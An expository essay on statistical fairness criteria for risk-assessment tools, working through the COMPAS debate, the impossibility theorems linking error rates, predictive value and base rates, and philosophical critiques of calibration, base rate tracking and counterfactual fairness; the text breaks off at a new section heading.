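ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were arrested again, then compared their COMPAS scores. Among those who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). Among those who were, it had failed to flag 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants. Some critics thought the cut-off for a flag was too low. When the reporters counted only "high" scores as flags, the share flagged among people who were not arrested again fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, which is a larger ratio.

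Northpointe answered that COMPAS satisfied *predictive parity*, meaning that a flagged defendant was about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race (Chouldechova, 2017, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*). The same table supports this, since 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again, as ProPublica had itself reported. Other critics of ProPublica's article argued that the right test was *calibration*, which compares people of different races who have the same score, and found that COMPAS passed that too.

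ProPublica responded that Northpointe was describing the tool from the viewpoint of its customers, mainly judges. A judge uses the score to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, whereas a defendant who would never have reoffended is concerned with the chance of being flagged anyway.

COMPAS did worse by Northpointe's standard when ProPublica compared men and women. Among defendants with high scores, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

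### Three rates

The two sides divided by different totals. Let TP be the number of true positives (people the tool flags who have the outcome), FP the false positives, FN the false negatives, and TN the true negatives (people without the outcome whom it doesn't flag). The three rates are:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN} \qquad \text{FNR} = \frac{FN}{FN + TP} \qquad \text{PPV} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

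The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags. The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool does not flag. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. At the imaginary university, 150 of the 250 flagged students failed the year, so the tool's PPV is 60%. The other 100 passed, so 40% of its flags were wrong. But 800 students passed in total, so its false positive rate is only 100/800 = 12.5%. The tool missed 50 of the 200 students who failed, a false negative rate of 25%.

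Predictive parity requires the positive predictive value (PPV) to be the same in every group. *Equalized odds* requires both the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) to be the same in every group. Northpointe defended its algorithm by citing predictive parity, while ProPublica criticized it for lacking equalized odds.

The choice of total also determines which mistakes in the data affect a measure. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters' dataset contained too many people with a new arrest, which raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive rate excludes those people, so it hardly changed. The false negative rate also hardly changed, but the PPV was too high. If the extra people had the same mix of scores as other reoffenders, the correct PPV for all defendants was about 52%, not 61%.

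### Why the rates can't all match

Chouldechova showed that the three rates and the base rate are tied together, so that any three of them determine the fourth. The derivation only takes counting. Suppose a group has $N$ people and a base rate of $p$, so $pN$ people have the outcome. The tool catches a share $1 - \text{FNR}$ of them:

$$TP = (1 - \text{FNR}) \times pN$$

For every correct flag there are $(1 - \text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. With a PPV of 60%, for example, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones. Therefore:

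$$FP = \frac{1 - \text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1 - \text{FNR}) \times pN$$

Dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1 - \text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1 - \text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both groups. The first factor is larger for the group with the higher base rate, so that group's false positive rate has to be higher.

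A hypothetical tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 60% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 40% in each of two groups of 100 people, whose base rates are 50% and 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 50 | 30 |
| Correct flags | 30 | 18 |
| Wrong flags | 20 | 12 |
| People without the outcome | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 12/70 = 17% |

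The tool wrongly flags a larger share of the people in group A who lack the outcome, though nobody designed it to be harsher on that group. Group A's higher base rate leads to more correct flags and, with equal PPV, more wrong ones too. Those wrong flags fall on fewer people, because fewer people in group A lack the outcome.

In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the first factor in the formula is 1.63 times as large for black defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders (72% against 52%), which multiplies their false positive rate by another 1.38. Its flags were right slightly more often for black defendants, which multiplies the rate by 0.85. The product is 1.91, the gap that ProPublica described as nearly double. Even if the PPV and FNR had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would still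 have been 63% higher for black defendants.

A developer can choose which rate to leave unequal. Starting from the same two groups:

| Rates made equal | Group A: FPR, FNR, PPV | Group B: FPR, FNR, PPV |
|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 40%, 40%, 60% | 17%, 40%, 60% |
| PPV and FPR | 17%, 74%, 60% | 17%, 40%, 60% |
| FPR and FNR | 40%, 40%, 60% | 40%, 40%, 39% |

In the second row, the tool wrongly flags fewer people in group A, but it now misses 37 of the 50 people in that group who have the outcome. Chouldechova calculated that the same approach would raise COMPAS's false negative rate for black defendants from 28% to about 70%. In the third row, the tool wrongly flags 16 more people in group B, which makes the error rates equal without helping anyone in group A.

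Chouldechova suggests that unequal positive predictive values (PPVs) may still be the best choice in some cases. A more sensible way to produce them is to set a different threshold for each group, so that a score of 6 might lead to a flag in one group but not in the other. Moving a single threshold for everyone doesn't remove the gap in error rates between groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculated these rates for a calibrated score, with base rates of 50% and 30%, and found a gap across the whole range of thresholds.

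The formula has two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, all three rates can be equal. If the tool never flags anyone wrongly, its PPV is 100% and its FPR is 0% in every group, whatever the base rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the second exception as a perfect classifier, which is slightly too strict, because a tool that flags no one wrongly but misses 40% of the cases in each group also has equal rates. Among the people such a tool doesn't flag, however, 20 of 70 in group A would have the outcome (29%), compared with 12 of 82 in group B (15%).

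### Scores instead of flags

The trouble might seem to come from turning a score into a yes or no, since a threshold treats someone just above it very differently from someone just below. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict exists between the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: among people in each group with a score of, say, 0.7, 70% have the outcome.
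- *Balance for the positive class*: people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly, giving 1 to everyone who has the outcome and 0 to everyone else.

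A short argument shows why. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate $p$. Let $x$ be the average score of people with the outcome and $y$ the average score of people without it. Then:

$$px + (1-p)y = p, \quad \text{so} \quad (1-p)y = p(1-x)$$

The two balance conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the equation gives $y = 1 - x$ in group A and $y = 0.43(1 - x)$ in group B. The same $x$ and $y$ can satisfy both equations only if $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, which is perfect prediction. If people with the outcome score 0.6 on average in both groups, people without it must average 0.40 in group A and 0.17 in group B. These averages equal the false positive rates in the example with flags.

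Better data would not remove the limit this theorem sets unless they made prediction perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that, for each set of features, the tool already has the exact share of people who have the outcome. Its predictions can still be wrong because two people with identical records may behave differently. The theorem also applies to human judges who estimate risks without an algorithm.

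The other exception, equal base rates, does not guarantee a useful score. A tool could meet all three conditions by giving everyone the group average, which would not help a judge distinguish between individuals. More informative scores may also meet the conditions, but developers would still have to find one.

A tool can be calibrated without satisfying predictive parity, though the two sound so similar that people often treat them as one standard. Suppose a tool flags everyone with a score above 0.5, and every flagged person has a score of either 0.9 or 0.6. In group A, 50 people have each score. In group B, 10 people have 0.9 and 90 have 0.6. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, 75 of the 100 flagged people in group A will have the outcome (45 + 30), compared with 63 in group B (9 + 54). The tool therefore fails predictive parity, because a flagged person is more likely to have the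 outcome in group A than in group B.

*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) gives a method for turning calibrated scores into decisions that satisfy predictive parity, both among people the tool flags and among those it doesn't. Of the decision rules that satisfy it, the method can pick the one whose error rates differ least between groups, often with little loss of performance. However, the method has to know each person's group. It may also decide some cases partly at random, which a court might find hard to explain to a defendant.

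### Equal flag rates

*Demographic parity*, which requires the tool to flag the same share of each group, also conflicts with the other criteria, and even with perfect accuracy. A tool that made no mistakes would flag 50 people in group A and 30 in group B. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that the gap in such a tool's flag rates would equal the gap in base rates.

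To see the conflict with equalized odds, write a group's flag rate as

$$\text{flag rate} = p(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1-p)\text{FPR}$$

If both groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their flag rates can be equal only if $1 - \text{FNR} = \text{FPR}$. The tool would then flag people with the outcome as often as people without it, so its flags would carry no information about the outcome.

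*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives an invented example of a bank that receives more mortgage applications than it can investigate. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 would repay on time, and of 2,000 younger workers, 200 would. The bank shortlists 1,800 experienced workers, including 600 who would repay, and 600 younger workers, including 60 who would repay. It therefore shortlists 30% of the reliable applicants and 30% of the unreliable ones in each group. This satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds, but the bank could have got the same result by choosing applicants at random.

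Many legal and professional frameworks use demographic parity because an auditor can check it without knowing who would have repaid a loan. Bargh and colleagues, at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, want auditors to check whether base rates differ between groups before relying on demographic parity. This is sensible advice, but people usually choose demographic parity because nobody has a trustworthy record of the outcome, and without one the base rates are uncertain too.

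Demographic parity and equal PPVs can coexist if nothing else has to match. If the tool flags 30 people in each group and is right about 18 of them, both the flag rates and the PPVs are equal. But it misses 32 of the 50 people with the outcome in group A (64%) and 12 of the 30 in group B (40%). Among the people it doesn't flag, 46% in group A have the outcome, compared with 17% in group B. Calibrated scores can't have the same average in both groups when base rates differ, because each group's average score has to equal its base rate.

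*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a general version of this conflict. When base rates differ between two groups, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of three requirements across the groups: the same distribution of scores, the same error rates at every threshold, and the same meaning for each score. Long before COMPAS, researchers who studied educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had shown that several definitions of a fair test were incompatible.

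The paper's title refers to a broader result. If the data for two groups differ at all, a tool can pass every test on a finite checklist and still fail some other test, even when the base rates are equal. In the proof, any difference between the groups' data counts as failing some possible test, including differences that nobody would call unfair. The result is therefore a good reason not to treat passing a checklist as a guarantee of fairness, but it doesn't show that every tool wrongs somebody.

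### What the theorems leave open

These results show only that certain rates can't all be equal, though they are often summed up as "fairness is impossible". An algorithm can still equalize one of those rates, which is enough for someone who thinks only that rate matters in a given setting. The results also don't conflict with the view that fairness isn't a matter of equal rates at all. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend how to settle the conflict.

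The theorems don't justify COMPAS's error rates either. They show that a tool with predictive parity had to have some gap in its error rates in Broward County, but the size of the gap depends on how accurate the tool is. COMPAS was not very accurate. ProPublica estimated that its low, medium and high labels correctly ranked a pair of defendants, only one of whom reoffended, about 64% of the time. In the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, raising the PPV to 80% and lowering the FNR to 20% would reduce the false positive rates from 40% and 17% to 20% and 9%. The gap would shrink from 23 percentage points to 11, and both groups would be better off.

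Nor do they explain why the base rates differed, or whether uneven policing had distorted them, a possibility that Chouldechova acknowledges.

Chouldechova also checked whether the gap came from differences in the defendants' records. Among people who didn't reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. They were still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. Longer records and more serious charges therefore don't fully explain the gap. The remaining difference doesn't show that COMPAS used race, because defendants also answered a questionnaire, and their answers could differ between groups.

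### Getting close

Exact equality is a strict demand, and few people would object to false positive rates of 20% and 21% in two groups. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that as the permitted gaps shrink to zero, their fairness conditions can be met together only when base rates are close to equal or prediction is close to perfect. This leaves open how far base rates can differ, and how imperfect prediction can be, when the permitted gaps are, say, five percentage points.

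*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that there is often plenty of room to satisfy several definitions of fairness approximately. The paper first replaces the positive predictive value (PPV) with overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right. This makes the problem much easier, because if the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) are both 30%, then 70% of predictions are right in any group, whatever its base rate. With base rates 20 points apart and a tolerance of five points, the paper's formula leaves 75% of all combinations of FPR and FNR available.

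When the researchers added PPV back, they found no simple formula and used a computer to count the possible combinations of rates in whole percentage points. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations were possible as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart.

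Here is one such combination for two groups of 1,000, again with base rates of 50% and 30%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 325 | 225 |
| Correct flags | 275 | 180 |
| PPV | 85% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 45% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 6% |

No gap exceeds five percentage points, but the flags are correct far more often than COMPAS's were. Even so, an innocent person in group A is about one and a half times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. When the rates are low, a tolerance set in percentage points allows large relative differences.

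Bell and colleagues also examined five real datasets, covering school exams in Ukraine and Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and census data from the United States. In 29 of 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of grouping people, all three rates could nearly match for at least one number of people selected. The exceptions included a German exam where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. In the diabetes data, where the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, the three rates could nearly match only when the tool selected between 5% and 10% of patients.

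These results are more optimistic than a working tool's would be, because the researchers' program searched for a suitable set of people using their actual outcomes, which no tool can know in advance. A tool may be unable to identify such a set from people's features alone. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model that can do so is the next problem.

Smola and Smola worked out the minimum price of information for tools that try to combine demographic parity with equalized odds. For a yes-or-no decision, it is:

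$$\text{gap in flag rates} + \text{larger gap in error rates} \;\geq\; |p_A - p_B| \times |1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}|$$

The last factor measures how much better the tool is than a lottery. In the earlier case, both groups had an FPR and an FNR of 40%. The tool catches 60% of people with the outcome and flags 40% of those without it, a difference of 20 points. With base rates 20 points apart, the gaps must add up to at least 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 points. The tool flags 50 people in group A and 46 in group B, and its error rates are equal across the groups, so the total is exactly the minimum. Halving that gap while keeping the error rates equal would also halve the tool's advantage over a lottery.

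They tested several existing methods for removing group information from data, using COMPAS records and two sets of income data. Most methods lost considerably more predictive information than the formula requires, so there is room for better ones. In all of their tests, equalizing error rates made predictions worse only for the group that the tool could otherwise have predicted better.

### Changing the base rates

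The reasoning so far treats base rates as fixed, but people sometimes change their behaviour because of how an institution will classify them. If a tax office audits more carefully, for instance, fewer people may cheat. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an institution uses this response to make the base rates equal.

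In their procedure, the institution first adjusts its decisions, partly at random, to make the error rates equal in both groups. It then changes the stakes, such as the size of a fine or a benefit, until people in both groups comply equally often, which makes the base rates equal. With equal error rates and equal base rates, the PPVs are equal too, so the conflict disappears.

However, two people from different groups may then receive the same decision and face different consequences. If one group finds it harder to comply, its members might need a larger reward for complying or a larger penalty for failing to. Penn and Patty point out that governments already do similar things with means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income. In some cases in their model, equal stakes are enough to equalize error rates. Where they are not, a city could report identical error rates by fining one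 racial group $200 and another $100 for the same offence, but it would still have to defend the fines.

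## Does any statistical measure capture fairness?

The impossibility results create a moral dilemma only if fairness requires at least two of the conflicting measures. Several philosophers deny that it does. Some think only one measure matters. Others think no measure defines fairness, though an unequal rate can still be a good reason to suspect something is wrong.

### People, coins and rooms

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) collects eleven measures that researchers have proposed as necessary conditions for fairness. Hedden tests them by inventing an obviously fair algorithm and checking which measures it fails. One case is enough to reject a measure, because a condition that a fair algorithm can fail isn't necessary for fairness.

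In the invented case, everyone gets a coin at random. The coins are weighted differently, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. People are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The algorithm predicts whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads whenever the score is above 0.5.

Suppose that in room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have 0.6 and 10 have 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict, each room gets 10 heads from 20 people (9 + 1 in room A and 6 + 4 in room B). The base rates are equal, and the scores are calibrated in both rooms. The other ten measures all differ:

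| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 88% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
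| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Hedden argues that the algorithm treats nobody unfairly because of their room. It ignores the rooms and uses the right information, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Fairness therefore can't require any of these ten measures to be equal. The example doesn't rule out calibration within groups as a requirement, because this algorithm can't violate it, since a coin labelled 0.6 has a 60% chance of landing heads in either room.

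Passing one test doesn't show that calibration is necessary, so Hedden adds a reason in its favour. If a score of 0.6 meant a 60% chance of heads in one room and a 40% chance in the other, anyone using the scores would have to take a person's room into account when interpreting them. That looks like treating people differently because of their group. Hedden still says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary, partly because it can conflict with the rule that an algorithm should ignore group membership. Suppose the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that all the coins in room A had a 10% chance of heads and all those in room B had a 30% chance. The algorithm could then give calibrated scores only by using the room. Hedden would rather give up the rule than calibration in such a case.

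Critics have attacked the argument from both sides. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that calibration isn't necessary either, because we don't usually call hiring unfairly biased just for lacking it. But an example may weaken that intuition. If 60% of the men whom an interviewer rates 7 out of 10 go on to do well, compared with 80% of the women with the same rating, the interviewer has been underrating women, and many people would call that unfair.

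Other critics reject the comparison with coins. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises one reply to Hedden, that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden grants that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and don't affect which coin a person has, but answers that a single counterexample is still enough, which is true if the condition is supposed to hold for every pair of groups. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar and Stone (2023) argue that past injustice towards a group can give us reasons to care about how well a model works for it, and that these reasons needn't apply in every possible world. Someone who wants equal error rates for such reasons can accept what Hedden says about rooms.

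### What a score means for one person

People often defend calibration by saying it makes a score "mean the same thing" for every group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups at once. Suppose a tool gives a score of 8, meaning an 80% risk, to people in eight groups of equal size. The table shows the share of each group that has the outcome.

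| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8. For this score, the tool is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined. Her risk is 80% if we treat her as white or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we treat her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. Statisticians call the choice between these figures the *reference class problem*. Anyone who says that Emily's 8 means the same as a Black man's 8 because the tool is calibrated by race is assuming, without argument, that race is the right group to use.

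Developers can't solve the problem by checking calibration in more groups, because for any imperfect tool, one could define a group of exactly the people it gets wrong, and the scores wouldn't be calibrated within that group. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group. Hedden's coins avoid this difficulty because their labels contain everything relevant to the outcome, which no criminal record does.

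A defender of calibration could make the weaker claim that it protects Black people as a group from scores that are wrong on average. Hu replies that this is little comfort to an individual whose own score is wrong. The protection still matters, though, because a tool that overstated the risk of Black defendants in general would do more damage than one whose errors were scattered. Hu does not rule out using calibration as a diagnostic test, which may be all an auditor needs from it.

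### Base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a looser condition in 2022, *base rate tracking*. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, states it as a requirement that the gap between two groups' average scores equal the gap between their base rates:

$$\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B = p_A - p_B$$

Base rate tracking requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates, so that an algorithm treats groups differently only as far as they really differ. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that every calibrated score meets this condition, but that a score can meet it without being calibrated. If the base rates are 67% and 33%, a tool could give everyone in the first group a score of 83% and everyone in the second a score of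 50%. Both gaps are about 33 points, although every score is about 17 points too high. Base rate tracking is looser than calibration but still conflicts with equalized odds, even if one compares ratios instead of differences.

In Eva's example, which Hu reproduces, an insurer scores drivers by credit record alone. The drivers fall into four groups of equal size.

| | Score | Accident rate, young drivers | Accident rate, old drivers |
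|---|---|---|---|
| Good credit | 5% | 3.75% | 2.5% |
| Bad credit | 10% | 3.75% | 5% |
| Average | 7.5% | 3.75% | 3.75% |

The scores aren't calibrated by age, since a score of 5% corresponds to different accident rates for young and old drivers. But the two groups have the same average score and the same base rate. Eva concludes that the algorithm is fair to both age groups because its errors offset each other. Hu disagrees. An old driver with good credit gets the same score as a riskier young driver, and isn't helped by the fact that old drivers with bad credit get scores that are too low. The insurer also sorts young drivers by credit, which has nothing to do with their accidents.

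Eva's underlying idea, that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier, is also open to doubt. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, airports screen everyone's bags although passengers don't all pose the same risk, and many people think the screening is fair because it treats them alike.

### One threshold, different error rates

In Hedden's example, room A contained mostly clear cases and room B mostly close calls, so the algorithm made more mistakes in room B. Error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, even if a decision-maker holds everyone to the same standard. Hedden credits Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel with bringing this problem into the debate about algorithms.

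Suppose a judge detains every defendant whose risk of reoffending is at least 50%. Two groups of 100 defendants have the same base rate but a different spread of risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants at each level of risk | 50 at 10%, 50 at 50% | 80 at 20%, 20 at 70% |
| Would reoffend | 5 + 25 = 30 | 16 + 14 = 30 |
| Detained | 50 | 20 |
| Detained needlessly | 25 | 6 |
| False positive rate | 25/70 = 36% | 6/70 = 9% |
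| False negative rate | 5/30 = 17% | 16/30 = 53% |

A member of group A who wouldn't reoffend is four times as likely to be in jail as a member of group B who wouldn't, even though the judge treats people with the same risk alike. To raise group B's false positive rate to 36%, the judge would have to detain about 24 more people from that group whose risk is 20%. In the abstract of the talk *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel warns that rules of this kind can harm the groups they are meant to protect, and recommends treating similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate estimates available.

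*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) says that with calibrated scores and one threshold, the group with the higher base rate will have the higher false positive rate. This is usually but not always true. If 40 people in a group of 100 were certain to reoffend and the other 60 were certain not to, the false positive rate would be zero, even though the base rate would be higher than in either group above. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) proves that error rates must differ if, roughly, one group's members become steadily more common relative to the other's as the score rises.

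The spread-of-risk objection is strong against anyone who treats unequal error rates as proof of unfairness. But an auditor sees the spread of *estimated* risk, which also depends on how much information the tool has. If a bank has detailed records on one group and almost none on another, its scores for the second group will cluster around the average. Those scores can be calibrated and still lead the bank to deny a loan to every reliable borrower in the group. A bank could even produce this result on purpose by throwing records away. Goel makes a similar point in the same abstract, writing that calibration "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable".

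### The cost of a mistake

Long argues that unequal false positive rates aren't unfair in themselves. In Long's example, a lecturer marks two sections of a university course, and 80% of the B grades in each are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
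| Share of A papers given a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that students in his section who deserved an A were four times as likely as those in section 1 to be marked down this way. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the lecturer would have marked his paper the same way there. If nobody in a group has a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody has a complaint about unfairness between the groups.

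In the example, 18 of the 20 As in section 1 are right, but only 6 of the 10 in section 2 are, so an employer who knew these figures would trust an A from section 2 less. Long's answer to Filbert still holds if the lecturer judges only the paper. It is harder to apply to race, because a defendant who had been of another race might have had a different arrest record and given different answers to the COMPAS questionnaire.

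What matters, for Long, is how bad each kind of mistake is for the people who suffer it. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of detaining someone needlessly and $c_{FN}$ the cost of releasing someone who reoffends. A judge who wants to minimise the expected cost should detain people whose risk is above

$$p^* = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If needless detention is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. Long thinks detention may well do more harm to black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for those defendants. If needless detention were four times as bad for one group, its threshold would be 80%. This justification doesn't depend on base rates, whereas a rule of equal false positive rates ignores how bad each mistake is. If courts gave high-risk defendants a cash benefit instead of jailing them,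 the same rule would make it harder for black defendants to qualify.

Long admits that false positive rates can matter indirectly, because each needless detention may do more damage in a community where many people are already jailed needlessly. Long's formula also leaves out rights, and a judge may think that an innocent person has a right not to be jailed that no amount of harm can outweigh.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, is more sympathetic to ProPublica. Calibration bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, but fairness is mostly about what the judge does. A court that convicted white defendants only if their guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, but convicted black defendants if they were more likely guilty than not, would care less about convicting innocent people when they are black. Hellman suggests looking for such a double standard in the ratio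 of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. For COMPAS, this ratio is 45/28 = 1.6 for black defendants and 23/48 = 0.5 for white defendants.

Hellman doesn't treat an unequal ratio of errors as proof of unfairness. She accepts Corbett-Davies and Goel's point that a court should strike the same balance between errors for people about whom it has the same evidence, but that a group's error rates also include people with stronger or weaker evidence against them. In Hedden's rooms, the ratios were 3 and 1 even though nobody did anything wrong. When the group has suffered discrimination, however, Hellman thinks an unequal ratio is a reason to spend more on checking the data and to ask whether the tool is compounding an earlier injustice. Hedden also allows that unequal rates can be evidence of unfairness, so the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

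Hellman and Long might disagree more about remedies. Hellman believes US law forbids a higher threshold for one race, which would rule out Long's proposal. But Hellman thinks the law may allow an algorithm to use race in deciding which other facts to count. If unstable housing predicted reoffending only among white defendants, for example, the tool could ignore it for black defendants, and the better predictions would reduce both kinds of error.

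Babic and Johnson King (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, argue that fairness is an attitude of equal concern for what happens to people in each group, whatever the outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they follow Hellman in using the ratio of false positives to false negatives as preliminary evidence. This account fits the court with two standards of proof very well, but it fits the hospital tool less well, since the tool's makers could have cared equally about everyone and still chosen a bad label.

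Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. This test doesn't depend on anyone's attitude. Suppose a model is right about 90% of advantaged people and 70% of disadvantaged people, and a different one would be right about 89% and 80%. Keeping the first model would be hard to defend. The test also gives a sensible answer about the coins, because nobody can predict them any better. Its weakness is that "unreasonably" doesn't specify how much accuracy the advantaged group should give up.

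### Similar people, similar scores

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 to compare individuals instead of groups. Their rule of *individual fairness*, in Eva's notation, is

$$D(h(x), h(y)) \leq d(x, y)$$

Here $h(x)$ and $h(y)$ are two people's scores, $D$ is the distance between the scores, and $d$ measures how different the two people are for the task at hand. If two loan applicants differ by 0.1, their scores may differ by at most 0.1. A tool that gave everyone the same score would meet this requirement, so Eva suggests that the reverse requirement, that different people should get different scores, is equally justified.

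The difficulty is choosing $d$. Eva imagines an algorithm that predicts who will like the next James Bond film. To decide whether two people are similar in this respect, we need to know which of their traits matter and how much. A second algorithm could work that out from data, but then someone has to check whether that algorithm is fair. Equally accurate models may also rely on different traits, and so classify different people as similar.

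The same difficulty is more serious with race. If race counts towards $d$, two people who differ only in race may get different scores. If it doesn't, developers have to decide how to treat traits that correlate with race, such as neighbourhood. Eva prefers base rate tracking because base rates, unlike similarity, can be counted. But base rate tracking again raises Hu's question of which group's base rate to use for Emily.

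### The same person with another race

Filbert could have asked what grade he would have got in the other section. In 2017 Matt Kusner and colleagues based a definition of fairness on this kind of question. They call a decision *counterfactually fair* if the person would have received the same decision had they belonged to a different group. Testing this requires a *causal model*, which specifies what influences what. The analyst uses a person's data to estimate the background traits that group membership doesn't affect, changes the group in the model, and recalculates everything the group affects.

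One of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to buy red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to like red cars, but are no more aggressive than other drivers. Suppose a driver's liking for red equals their aggression, plus 2 points if they belong to that group. A member with a liking of 5 has an aggression of 3, and would have had a liking of 3 in any other group. Premiums based on car colour would therefore change with the driver's race, but premiums based on aggression wouldn't. The insurer has to know a driver's race to work out their aggression, so it would overcharge the group if it refused to look at race.

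The calculation assumes that race is separate from the traits it affects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, deny this. They imagine a hiring algorithm that isn't given applicants' sex but favours people who studied mathematics. Parents and schools steer boys towards mathematics and girls away from it. On their view, being steered towards mathematics is part of what it is to be male in our society, not a separate effect of being male. Changing a person's sex in the model while leaving the rest of their social position intact would then be contradictory, like asking what a married bachelor would earn.

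The same objection applies to simpler comparisons. Beigang (2023) proposes checking error rates and predictive parity among matched pairs, people who are alike except in the trait of interest. If a bank refuses a black applicant who earns less than a white applicant, an analyst who matches on income won't pair them. But if low income is part of the social position of black people, matching on income removes some of what the analyst wanted to study.

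Weinberger (2022) replies that researchers can keep the causal approach if they study the *signals* of race or sex. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race and leave the rest of their life as it was, but can change the name on a résumé and see whether the employer's answer changes. This works well for employers who react to names. It helps less with an algorithm that is given only a degree in mathematics, because someone first has to decide whether the degree is a signal of sex or just a qualification, which is the question Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's example raises.

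### Whether the data show real differences

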